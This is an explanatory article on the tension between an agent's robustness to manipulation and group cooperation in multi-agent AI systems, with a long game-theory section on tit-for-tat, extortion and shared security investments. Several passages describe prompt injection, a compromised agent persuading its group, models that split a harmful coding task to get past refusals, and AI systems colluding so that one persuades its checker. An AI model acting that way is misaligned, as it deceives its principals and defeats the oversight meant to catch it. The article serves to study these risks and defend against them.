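# Individual robustness and system-level cooperation in multi-agent systems

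## What individual robustness and system-level cooperation mean

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, such as AI programs, whose actions affect one another. People who build such systems usually want both individual robustness and system-level cooperation. Individual robustness means that each member keeps to its owner's aims when others try to trick or pressure it. System-level cooperation means that the members together get joint work done. The two properties can support each other, but a measure that improves one may damage the other.

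*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes travel-booking systems in which one AI agent compares flights, another handles hotels and a third negotiates the travelling party's preferences. Suppose the flight agent tells the hotel agent that the flight now lands on Tuesday instead of Monday, so the booking should move by a day. If this is true, the hotel agent should move the booking. If an attacker controls the flight agent, the message may be meant to cancel a room the traveller needs. A hotel agent that ignores every message it cannot verify is safe from the attacker, but it will leave the traveller with a room for the wrong night whenever a flight really changes.

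### Agents, owners and manipulation

In game theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue aims, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Much of the recent literature concerns a narrower kind of agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines an agent as a large language model (a program that produces text in reply to instructions) together with software that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as a browser, observe the result and repeat. An agent's principal, or owner for short, is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts.

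In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) define a system as multi-agent when it links two or more agents so that the behaviour of each can depend on the others. They point out that the number of underlying models does not matter. Two copies of one language model that write to each other form a multi-agent system, but one model that drafts ten answers and keeps the best does not.

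Manipulation means getting an agent to act against its own or its owner's aims through messages, pressure or strategic play. Individual robustness is how well an agent keeps to its aims when others try this. An agent can change its mind on good evidence without losing robustness, because it is still pursuing those aims. For example, a hotel agent that moves a booking because the flight did change is serving its owner. Receptivity is an agent's readiness to act on correct or useful input from others. Stubbornness is the weight an agent gives to its own starting opinion whatever others say. A stubborn agent is hard to manipulate as long as its starting opinion is sound, but it is equally hard to correct.

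Autonomy is easy to confuse with robustness. Reid and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean self-action, the degree to which an agent decides and acts without human intervention. An agent that spends money without asking anyone is highly autonomous in this sense, but it may still be gullible. Other writers use the word to mean an agent's freedom from outside pressure, which is much closer to robustness.

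### What an agent may have to resist

The simplest threat is a harmful instruction. *TrinityGuard* (2026), a framework for testing and protecting multi-agent systems, defines prompt injection as the manipulation of an agent's behaviour through malicious input. For example, a web page or a message from another agent contains a command, and the agent carries it out as if its owner had given it. To resist, the agent has to judge whether the author of the text had any right to give it orders, not whether the text is true.

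An attacker can mislead a group of agents by persuasion, without giving orders. In the attack that Abedini and colleagues study, the attacker controls one member of the group (a compromised agent) and has it argue for a wrong answer with great confidence and never give way. The attacker cannot rewrite the other agents' instructions, speak out of turn or change who talks to whom. Rules about authority are of little use here, because any agent may offer an opinion and the others must weigh it. Checking each statement for truth may not be enough either, because Yang and colleagues list cases in which truthful reports steer a group toward a false belief.

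An opponent can exploit an agent through its actions alone, without sending any messages. An agent's exploitability is how much an opponent can gain at the agent's expense by tailoring its own behaviour to that agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that people could gain large financial or political advantages by deploying agents that learn another agent's weaknesses through repeated interaction, or that issue credible threats. Such a threat may be sincere, in which case being good at detecting lies does not protect an agent from it.

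Evidence about how an agent handles one of these threats is therefore a poor guide to how it handles the others. For example, an agent that obeys only its owner may still abandon a correct answer when a colleague argues against it, and one that reads no messages may still lose to an opponent who has predicted its next move.

### Cooperation as a property of the group

System-level cooperation is how well agents achieve outcomes that require joint action. The usual standard comes from economics. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and an outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no such improvement remains. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) describes cooperation as a mutually beneficial set of actions when the players could have ended up with a worse set.

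Researchers measure this in different ways. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) scores a group by how well it maintains collective welfare under disruption and how quickly it recovers afterwards. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, compare what a group earns with the most it could have earned. In their test, agents lose nothing by helping each other and are all told to maximise group revenue, yet groups running OpenAI's o3 earned only 17% of the maximum, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini. Nobody was attacking these groups, so a poor group result does not prove that the members are too guarded.

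The qualities of the individual members also do not determine how well the group will perform. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. When the two models had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, even though each followed the rules it had learned. The same models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The experimenters created the conflict deliberately and used models that are now several generations old, so the result does not predict failure rates in real traffic, but the mechanism does not depend on the models being weak.

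The same gap exists for safety. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues (2024) tried to get language models to write vulnerable code. Single models produced it less than 3% of the time. When an adversary divided the work between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that refuses less often, the success rate rose to 43%. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that some pairs of agents are unsafe as a system even though each agent is safe on every input when it runs alone.

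A failure in a multi-agent system can come from a single agent rather than from the interaction between agents. To tell which, Yang and colleagues propose cutting the link between the agents and running the test again. If the failure is unchanged, it came from a single agent. If it shrinks, the interaction amplified it, and if it vanishes, the interaction created it. This check cannot be used for some failures, such as collusion, because they exist only in the relation between agents. Yang and colleagues also note that interaction can lower risk as well as raise it.

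### Obedience, consensus and collusion

A group may look cooperative and still do badly, for example because its members are only doing as someone tells them. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulated 80 networked agents and a language model that could run influence campaigns to make them more willing to cooperate. When the campaigns had no limits and included appeals to fear, the cooperation rate reached 0.873 and the score for autonomy (here, freedom from pressure) fell to 0.867. With rules against fear and exaggeration and a cap on intensity, cooperation was 0.770 and autonomy was 0.985.

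The size of this trade-off deserves some caution because the trade-off is built into the simulation's equations. Exposure to influence multiplied by susceptibility raises an agent's probability of cooperating and lowers its autonomy score, so the results are not evidence that pressure has either effect. The simulation is useful as a conceptual illustration that anyone who measures only the cooperation rate will rank the fear campaign first.

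Consensus can also be mistaken for cooperation. Reid and colleagues describe a conformity bias in language models that developers have trained to be agreeable. In a group, these models move towards the apparent majority view instead of checking for themselves, so when ten agents agree, nine may only be repeating the opinion of one. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that agreement is weaker evidence than it appears when the members share a model, a source or an attacker's influence. A group can also cooperate well without agreeing, for instance by dividing a search among members who have different hunches.

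Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, typically secret and at the expense of others, as when sellers jointly keep prices high. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts it with coordination failure, in which agents work at cross-purposes. Whether joint action counts as a success therefore depends on whose welfare is considered. The whole system can benefit when each agent resists collusion. For example, many safety schemes have one AI system check the work of another, and these fail if the other system persuades the checker to collude.

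### Guarding against the worst case in two games

Game theory offers a precise version of the guarded agent, a player who follows the maximin rule. This player chooses the action whose worst possible result is best, which guarantees at least that result whatever the opponents do. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

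In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The worst payoff is 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so maximin players defect and get 1 each. Mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

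Defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so even players with no fear of exploitation would reach this result. The game is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues note that a conditional commitment could change the outcome. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other must choose between 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and will cooperate. The committed player is then both cooperative and safe from exploitation.

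In the stag hunt, caution alone can prevent cooperation. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hunting stag together gives each a payoff of 4, hunting stag alone gives 0, and hunting hare gives 3 whatever the other does. The worst result is 0 for stag and 3 for hare, so maximin players hunt hare and each get 3 instead of 4. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, so neither hunter has a reason to leave a joint stag hunt, and the only obstacle is doubt about the partner. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag gives an average payoff of 4*p*, which exceeds 3 only when *p* is above 3/4. At a probability of 0.7, even a hunter who cares only about average payoff hunts hare.

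A player who hunts hare is perfectly robust, because nothing its partner says or does can change its payoff. It therefore has no use for its partner's promises, even though a promise would help in this game. Dafoe and colleagues observe that announcing "stag" commits the speaker, because if the partner believes the announcement and hunts stag, the speaker does best by hunting stag too. Two hunters who believe each other get 4 each, compared with 3 each if they dismiss unverified promises and hunt hare.

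Maximin does not capture every sense of robustness. In the game of chicken, it conflicts with refusing to give in to bullying. Two drivers head towards each other. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, both get 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does; if only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A driver who follows maximin swerves, and is therefore open to pressure from anyone known never to yield. A driver who always goes straight is immune to this pressure, but two such drivers crash. Incompatible demands over a shared resource can end in the same way.

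In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can use a secure strategy without giving up any payoff against a competent opponent. This is because the maximin strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, provided that players may randomise. Its guaranteed payoff holds even if the opponent departs from equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues explain that designers can therefore build a very strong player without considering who its opponent will be. When players have interests in common, however, there may be many good solutions that are incompatible with each other, such as driving on the left and driving on the right.

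### Where the question arose

Many of the best-known successes of AI in games, such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, came from zero-sum games. Dafoe and colleagues argued in 2020 that the field had focused too much on such games. They counted citations, using keywords as a rough guide to subject, and found that around 10–15% of multi-agent citations in machine learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Yet pure conflict is rare among possible games. Of the 144 distinct games that arise when two players with two actions each rank the outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

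They proposed a research field called Cooperative AI and drew a distinction that underlies the present topic. From the individual perspective, a researcher asks how one agent can best reach its goals among others. From the planner perspective, the researcher asks how a whole population can do well, and what rules or institutions would help. They saw early on that cooperative skills can also be used against others, since understanding its partners helps an agent find their weak points as well as arrangements that suit everyone. They hoped, and offered as a hypothesis, that broad gains in cooperative skill would do more good than harm, because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when all sides have them.

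Hammond and colleagues (2025) sort failures in systems of advanced AI agents by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal and still fail, conflict when agents with different goals fail to reach the Pareto frontier, and collusion when agents work together against the wishes of others. Hammond and colleagues also argue that alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the values and preferences of its principal, is not enough. Capable agents that are each faithful to their owners may still produce disastrous results together, even if their objectives are very similar. They say that most safety research had examined one system at a time, and that adversarial tests typically assumed a malicious human user, which leaves out attacks by other agents.

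### Refusing more and discriminating better

An agent can reduce the harmful input it accepts by refusing more input of every kind, or by getting better at telling harmful input from useful input, an ability called discrimination. Much of the apparent conflict between robustness and cooperation comes from treating these two kinds of resistance as one.

Suppose an agent receives 100 messages from other agents in its system. Accepting a message adds 1 point to its score if the message is useful, as 90 are, and subtracts 3 if it is malicious, as the other 10 are. A refused message counts as 0. An open agent accepts 90% of the useful messages and 50% of the malicious ones, and scores 81 − 15 = 66. A stricter agent accepts 50% of the useful messages and 10% of the malicious ones, and scores 45 − 3 = 42. A more discriminating agent accepts 90% and 10% respectively, and scores 81 − 3 = 78. The table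 repeats the calculation with a loss of 20 points for each malicious message accepted.

| Agent | Useful messages accepted | Malicious messages accepted | Score if each malicious message costs 3 | Score if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 90% | 50% | 66 | −19 |
| Stricter | 50% | 10% | 42 | 25 |
| More discriminating | 90% | 10% | 78 | 61 |

At the lower stakes, the stricter agent does worse than the open agent, which has no filter and would score 90 − 30 = 60. At the higher stakes, the stricter agent avoids a loss. The two agents tie at 36 when each malicious message takes 9 off the score, and above that the stricter agent does better. The discriminating agent beats both at either level of stakes.

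A test that consists only of attacks would rate the stricter and the discriminating agent as equally robust, because each accepts one malicious message in ten, even though the stricter one rejects half of what its colleagues send. The scores in the table also leave out the effect on those colleagues, who may have to repeat work or wait when the agent rejects a sound message. Strictness can therefore harm the group more than the table shows.

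The defences that Abedini and colleagues compare differ in the same way. Making every agent more stubborn protects a group of language models from a persuasive attacker, but it also makes consensus harder to reach, an effect that experiments on such groups have begun to measure. Their own proposal lowers an agent's trust only in neighbours that behave suspiciously. It tries to distinguish attackers from other agents, which depends on the attacker behaving in a way that reveals it.

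If an agent can't get better at telling malicious messages from harmless ones, how strict it should be depends on where it works. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by a single organisation that knows the origin of every agent from shared platforms with common rules and from the open internet, where distrust is the default and each interaction needs checking. The share of malicious messages may differ between these settings. In the example above, with a penalty of 3 for each malicious message, the open agent scores higher than the stricter one when fewer than 25 messages in 100 are malicious, and lower when more than 25 are.

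## Repeated games in which players guard against exploitation

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players play the game repeatedly, so each can decide whether to cooperate based on what the other did in earlier rounds. Each round has the same payoffs as the one-shot game: R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection, T = 5 for a lone defector and S = 0 for a lone cooperator.

### Tit-for-tat

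A player who defects in every round is guaranteed a payoff of at least 1 per round and never scores less than its opponent, but two such players each get only a third of what they would get if both cooperated.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *Evolutionary games on graphs* credits the strategy to Anatol Rapoport. Tit-for-tat won the computer tournaments in which Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, matched strategies against one another. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod found that successful strategies were never the first to defect, retaliated when the other player defected, cooperated again once the other player did, and followed a rule that was easy to recognise.

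Retaliation limits how much an opponent can exploit a player. When an opponent defects against a cooperating tit-for-tat player, it wins that round 5 to 0. Tit-for-tat then defects through the next round in which the opponent cooperates, winning that round 5 to 0. Because the opponent cannot win a second round before tit-for-tat wins one back, it is never more than 5 points ahead, however long the game lasts. Tit-for-tat's total after *n* rounds is at least *n* − 1, one point less than constant defection guarantees, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero over a long game. A player can therefore be almost unexploitable and still cooperate fully with anyone willing to do the same.

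The opponent also needs a reason to cooperate. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *w* that another follows. Against tit-for-tat, an opponent has only three plans worth comparing:

- Always cooperating earns 3/(1 − *w*) in total.
- Always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 afterwards, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − *w*²).

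Cooperation is at least as good as constant defection when *w* is 1/2 or more, and at least as good as alternating when *w* is 2/3 or more. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium if the game lasts three rounds or more on average. The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

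Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. Mutual tit-for-tat can be an equilibrium, but two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by cooperating alone. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point to these two equilibria as a problem for learning agents, which can settle on mutual defection even though tit-for-tat would give all of them higher payoffs.

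### What rare mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Suppose both players use tit-for-tat, but in each round each player has a small probability ε of making the opposite of its intended move. A round can end in CC, CD, DC or DD, where C is cooperation, D is defection and the first player's move is listed first. Each player copies the other's last move, so without further mistakes CC and DD each repeat forever, while CD and DC alternate. One mistaken defection during mutual cooperation therefore leads the players to take turns defecting.

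Only another mistake can end the feud. The long-run average follows from how often mistakes move the pair between mutual cooperation, feuding and mutual defection:

1. From CC, a slip by either player starts a feud, so the pair leaves CC with a probability of about 2ε per round.
2. During a feud, one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the one due to defect slips, the pair returns to CC. If the one due to cooperate slips, the pair falls into DD. Each of these has a probability of about ε.
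3. From DD, a slip by either player starts a feud, again with a probability of about 2ε.

In the long run the pair must enter CC as often as it leaves. If it spends a share *f* of its time feuding, then 2ε times the share of time in CC equals ε*f*, so the share in CC is *f*/2. The same reasoning gives *f*/2 for DD. The three shares add up to 1, so *f* is 1/2, and CC and DD each take up a quarter of the time. The feuding half divides equally between CD and DC, so each player's average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

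Two players who chose every move by tossing a coin would also average 2.25. The result does not depend on the error rate, so making mistakes rarer only delays the damage. With an error rate of 1%, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, so a shorter game may have none. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, reported that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament with noise, in which tit-for-tat did rather poorly and generous strategies, which cooperated more than their partners, did well.

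### How much a player can afford to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates. After a defection, it cooperates with probability *g* and otherwise retaliates. In each round of a feud, the player due to retaliate forgives with probability *g*, so a feud lasts 1/*g* rounds on average, or three rounds if *g* is 1/3. The average payoff of a generous pair approaches 3 as mistakes become rarer, and is about 2.97 when the error rate is 1% and *g* is 1/3.

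A player who forgives risks being exploited by an opponent who defects on purpose. If the player forgives a defection with probability *g*, an opponent who always defects earns 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*g*. This exceeds the 3 it would get by cooperating only if *g* is above 1/2. An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating can gain at a lower *g*. It earns 5 when it defects, because the player is sure to cooperate that round. When it then cooperates, it earns 3 if forgiven and 0 otherwise. Its average over the two rounds is (5 + 3*g*)/2, which exceeds 3 if *g* is above 1/3. The highest safe value of *g* at these payoffs is therefore 1/3. For other payoffs it is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

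Molander concluded that a player can add some unconditional generosity without risking exploitation. This holds if the opponent wants the highest possible score, since cooperating is then the opponent's best choice as long as *g* is below the ceiling. But an opponent who wants to outscore the player, or who cannot learn, may still defect. With *g* at 1/3, a constant defector earns about 2.33 a round while the generous player earns about 0.67, compared with 1 for tit-for-tat. The generous player also keeps falling further behind, whereas tit-for-tat falls behind only once.

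The table compares five strategies over a long game with very rare mistakes. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. After a mistake, two players using this strategy both defect once and then both return to cooperation.

| Strategy | Average with a copy of itself | Average against a constant defector | What the constant defector earns |
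|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (*g* = 1/3) | 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

Among these five, every strategy that recovers from mistakes loses some payoff to a constant defector. How much this matters depends on the population. In 1992, Nowak and Sigmund simulated a competition that began with equal numbers of 100 strategies, each defined by its probability of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. At first the strategy closest to constant defection seemed about to eliminate the rest. Generous tit-for-tat eventually replaced all the others, but only after a strategy close to tit-for-tat had spread and reduced the number of defectors. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), which studies a game in which the players move in turn,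 likewise finds that forgiveness fails when exploiters dominate the population or when the benefit of cooperation is too small.

A longer memory can reduce this trade-off, because it helps a player distinguish a mistake from deliberate exploitation. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes a rule that corrects errors without random forgiveness and still prevents repeated exploitation. The paper assumes that players sometimes make the wrong move but always observe both players' moves correctly. A player that knows it defected by mistake can then accept the retaliation and cooperate instead of retaliating in turn. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* studies "friendly rivals", strategies that cooperate with copies of themselves despite rare errors and never get a lower long-run average payoff than their opponent. A supercomputer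 search found that a tiny fraction of the deterministic strategies that remember three rounds have both properties.

That result concerns two players in an endless game without discounting, so it does not identify a best strategy for all conditions. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that performed well across the different kinds of tournament.

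### Extortion

Tit-for-tat ties the two players' scores together, so that neither gets far ahead. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can also tie them together on unequal terms. Call the players X and Y and their long-run average scores s_X and s_Y. Player X can enforce the relation

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

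whatever Y does. Each side of the equation measures a gain over mutual defection, and χ (the Greek letter chi) is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, X gains three points over mutual defection for every point Y gains. This is extortion in the game-theoretic sense, a strategy that rewards the other player for cooperating while keeping the larger share of the gain.

X needs to remember only the last round. Its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round. Press and Dyson proved their result with determinants, and named the wider family "zero-determinant strategies", but there is a shorter way to see why it works. Take X's probability of cooperating in the next round and subtract 1 if X has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected. In the long run X's rate of cooperation is steady, so these differences must average zero. X can choose its probabilities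 so that the difference after each outcome is a fixed multiple of

(X's payoff − P) − χ(Y's payoff − P).

The average of this expression must then be zero too, and that is the relation above.

With χ at 3 and a multiple of 1/26, the strategy works out as follows:

- After mutual cooperation, the expression is 2 − 3 × 2 = −4, so X cooperates with probability 1 − 4/26, or 11/13.
- After X has cooperated and Y has defected, it is −1 − 3 × 4 = −13, so X cooperates with probability 1/2.
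- After X has defected and Y has cooperated, it is 4 + 3 × 1 = 7, so X cooperates with probability 7/26.
- After mutual defection, it is 0, so X never cooperates.

If Y always cooperates, X switches from cooperation to defection with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26, so on average it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. Y then earns an average of 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91, per round. X earns (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, which is more than it could get from mutual cooperation. If Y always defects, X stops cooperating for good after the first round of mutual defection, and both players' averages end near 1.

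Whenever Y raises its own score, X's score rises by three times as much. A player who adjusts its strategy to earn more will therefore tend to reward the extortioner. Press and Dyson simulated such a player against an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they plotted, Y moved by small steps to full cooperation, leaving X with 3.94 and Y with 1.59. They had no proof that this always happens, but every other run they tried ended the same way. A longer memory does not help Y escape, because against an opponent who remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory produces the same scores as some strategy that remembers one round.

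A learner that attends only to its own score is easy to exploit. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* points out that full cooperation brings the highest payoff against both extortionate and generous strategies of the Press–Dyson type. The learner will therefore treat both partners alike, even though only the generous one shares the gains fairly.

### Whether refusing extortion pays

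A player who refuses to give in to extortion immediately lowers the pair's total payoff. When Y gives in to an extortion factor of 3, the two players together earn about 5.64 a round (62/11), which is 94% of the 6 they would earn from mutual cooperation. When Y refuses and always defects, they earn 2. Judged by total payoff, the pair is a better system when Y gives in, but this measure does not reflect that the extortioner takes about two thirds of the total.

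Refusal can still be worthwhile for Y if it makes X change its strategy. In each round of refusal, Y earns 10/11 of a point less than it would by yielding, and X earns 30/11 less. If X gives up and plays fairly, both earn 3 points a round, which for Y is 12/11 more than under extortion. Ignoring the rounds of transition, Y gains more than it loses from ten rounds of refusal if at least nine rounds of fair play follow.

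Whether Y gains by resisting therefore depends on whether X will respond. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects a low offer loses money, but a proposer who expects rejection has reason to offer more. If X has fixed its strategy and will not adjust it, then Y's "resistance is futile". X then has the same advantage as a driver in the game of chicken who never swerves, since commitment helps only against someone who is still free to adjust. If X is watching its own score, it may lower χ, perhaps to the fair value of 1. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) found that people facing extortion programs refused to cooperate fully. *Extortion outperforms generosity in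 iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reported a later experiment in which extortion earned more than generosity.

### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reverse Press and Dyson's assumption about who adapts by fixing Y's strategy and letting the extortioner choose χ. They call Y's strategy "unbending" if the extortioner's score falls whenever it demands a larger share, so its best choice is to lower χ to 1. Some unbending strategies achieve this without constant defection. They are generous, forgiving a little and cooperating fully with any partner who also cooperates fully.

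In one of their examples, Y enforces s_Y − 3 = 2(s_X − 3), so Y's score falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 by twice as much as X's. With the present payoffs, one such strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation and after a round in which it alone defected. It cooperates with probability 1/8 after a round in which only its partner defected, and with probability 1/4 after mutual defection. Against an extortioner, both players' enforced relations must hold at once, which determines the two scores. The next table compares these scores with those when Y yields completely.

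| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner against a yielding partner | Yielding partner | Extortioner against the unbending partner | Unbending partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

An extortioner who wants a higher score has reason to raise χ against the yielding partner and to lower it to 1 against the unbending one. In the second case, resistance leads to full cooperation and an equal split. But at any fixed χ above 1, the unbending player earns less than the extortioner and less than it would by yielding. It gains only if the extortioner lowers χ, and an extortioner who cares about staying ahead rather than about its own total has no reason to do so.

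Chen and Fu also let the adapting player choose from a wider range of strategies in a donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator gives up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit. Some unbending strategies led the adapting player to full cooperation from any starting point. With others, it ended in either cooperation or constant defection, depending on where it began. When both players adapted, the resistant one could still enforce fairness as long as it remained somewhat unbending. Chen and Fu acknowledge that a real player may struggle to recognise extortion by an unknown partner, and may give up resisting too soon because yielding brings a higher payoff in the short run.

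Their results also depend on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one-sided cooperation gives the pair a total of 5, more than the 2 they get from mutual defection, and an extortioner never scores below its partner. If one-sided cooperation gives the pair less than mutual defection, an extortioner can score below its partner. Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only in games of this second kind, where it outscores any extortioner, though both players get less than they would from mutual defection.

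### Extortion and generosity in evolving populations

In a population, a strategy has to do well against everyone it meets, including copies of itself. Extortioners do badly against each other, because they end up in mutual defection and earn 1 each, while two of the generous players in the last table earn 3 each. When an extortioner with a factor of 3 meets a generous player, the extortioner earns 2.20 and the generous player earns 1.40, so the extortioner comes out ahead in a group of two. If one extortioner joins three generous players, it still averages 2.20, but the generous players average (3 + 3 + 1.40)/3, or about 2.47. In a large population of extortioners, a single generous newcomer earns 1.40 while the extortioners earn about 1. If players copy whoever scores higher, generosity spreads in both of these larger groups, even though the extortioner wins every match against a generous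 player.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, establish a more general result for the donation game. They call a strategy robust if no new strategy can replace it in a population of N players with probability greater than 1/N, the probability expected by chance alone. The robust zero-determinant strategies are generous within limits. They cooperate fully with one another, and against any other player they accept a larger shortfall from the full-cooperation payoff than their opponent's, up to (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times as large. This limit is 1.97 in a population of 100 and approaches 2 in very large populations. A more forgiving strategy can be replaced by a defecting one.

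Stewart and Plotkin checked this by simulation. Populations of 100 that started with extortion and could adopt any zero-determinant strategy evolved towards generosity. In further simulations, newcomers could use any strategy based only on the previous round. Except in very small populations, where extortioners were common, the populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. The formula for the limit assumes that differences in payoff have only a weak effect on who copies whom. The analysis also assumes an endless game and a population of more than two players, each equally likely to meet any other.

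Chen and Fu obtained a similar result in populations of 100 at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Unbending strategies became more common than average, and extortioners almost vanished when selection was strong. One of these unbending strategies was the PSO Gambler, which a search algorithm had designed for high scores. Against an extortioner with a factor of 2, it scores 1.5 and the extortioner scores 2.0. The extortioner therefore does better in a population of two, but selection can favour the PSO Gambler once there are three players or more. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) places the players in a network where they meet only their neighbours. The share of PSO Gamblers stayed almost constant as the extortion factor rose, which limited the damage extortioners did to cooperation.

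*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) describes extortion as a possible catalyst for cooperation but not its end point. In a population of constant defectors, an extortioner earns 1 like everyone else, so it can spread by luck. Once extortioners are common, cooperation becomes advantageous, because a player who cooperates with an extortioner earns 1.91 at an extortion factor of 3, while two extortioners earn only 1 each against one another. The paper also finds that extortion does better when the two sides belong to separate populations, because extortioners then never play one another and so avoid mutual defection.

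## Games in which each agent pays for its own protection

A tit-for-tat player protects itself by retaliating when its partner defects. An agent can also protect itself by spending money or effort on a safeguard, such as a baggage scanner or anti-virus software. The safeguard's value to that agent depends on which safeguards the other agents have. Agents who each make the best choice for themselves can leave the group badly protected.

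### Interdependent security

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with two airlines that must each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. Screening stops an airline from accepting a bomb at its own check-in, but not from receiving one in a bag transferred from the other airline, because there is no time to examine transferred bags.

Suppose an explosion costs an airline 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 0.2 chance of an explosion from its own bags. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 0.1 chance that it passes a bomb to the first. Screening costs 185. The table gives one airline's expected cost.

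| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 185 | 285 |
| Do not screen | 200 | 280 |

An airline that screens alone pays 185 and still expects to lose 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to bags transferred from the other airline. If neither screens, each expects to lose 200 to its own bags and 0.8 × 100 = 80 to the other's. The 100 is multiplied by 0.8 because a transferred bomb does further damage only if the airline's own bags have not already destroyed the plane.

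Screening costs an airline less than not screening if the other airline screens (185 against 200), but more if the other does not (285 against 280). It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both airlines to screen and also for neither to screen, though each pays 95 more when neither does. As in the stag hunt, the only obstacle to both screening is each airline's doubt that the other will.

Here *p* is the direct risk, *q* is the risk from an unprotected neighbour, and *L* is the loss. Screening is worth *pL* = 200 to an airline if its partner also screens, but only *pL*(1 − *q*) = 180 if the partner does not, because the partner's bags will still destroy some of the planes that screening saves from the airline's own bags. At a price below 180 both airlines screen, and between 180 and 200 there are two equilibria. Between 200 and 280 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither airline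 screens although both would be better off if both did.

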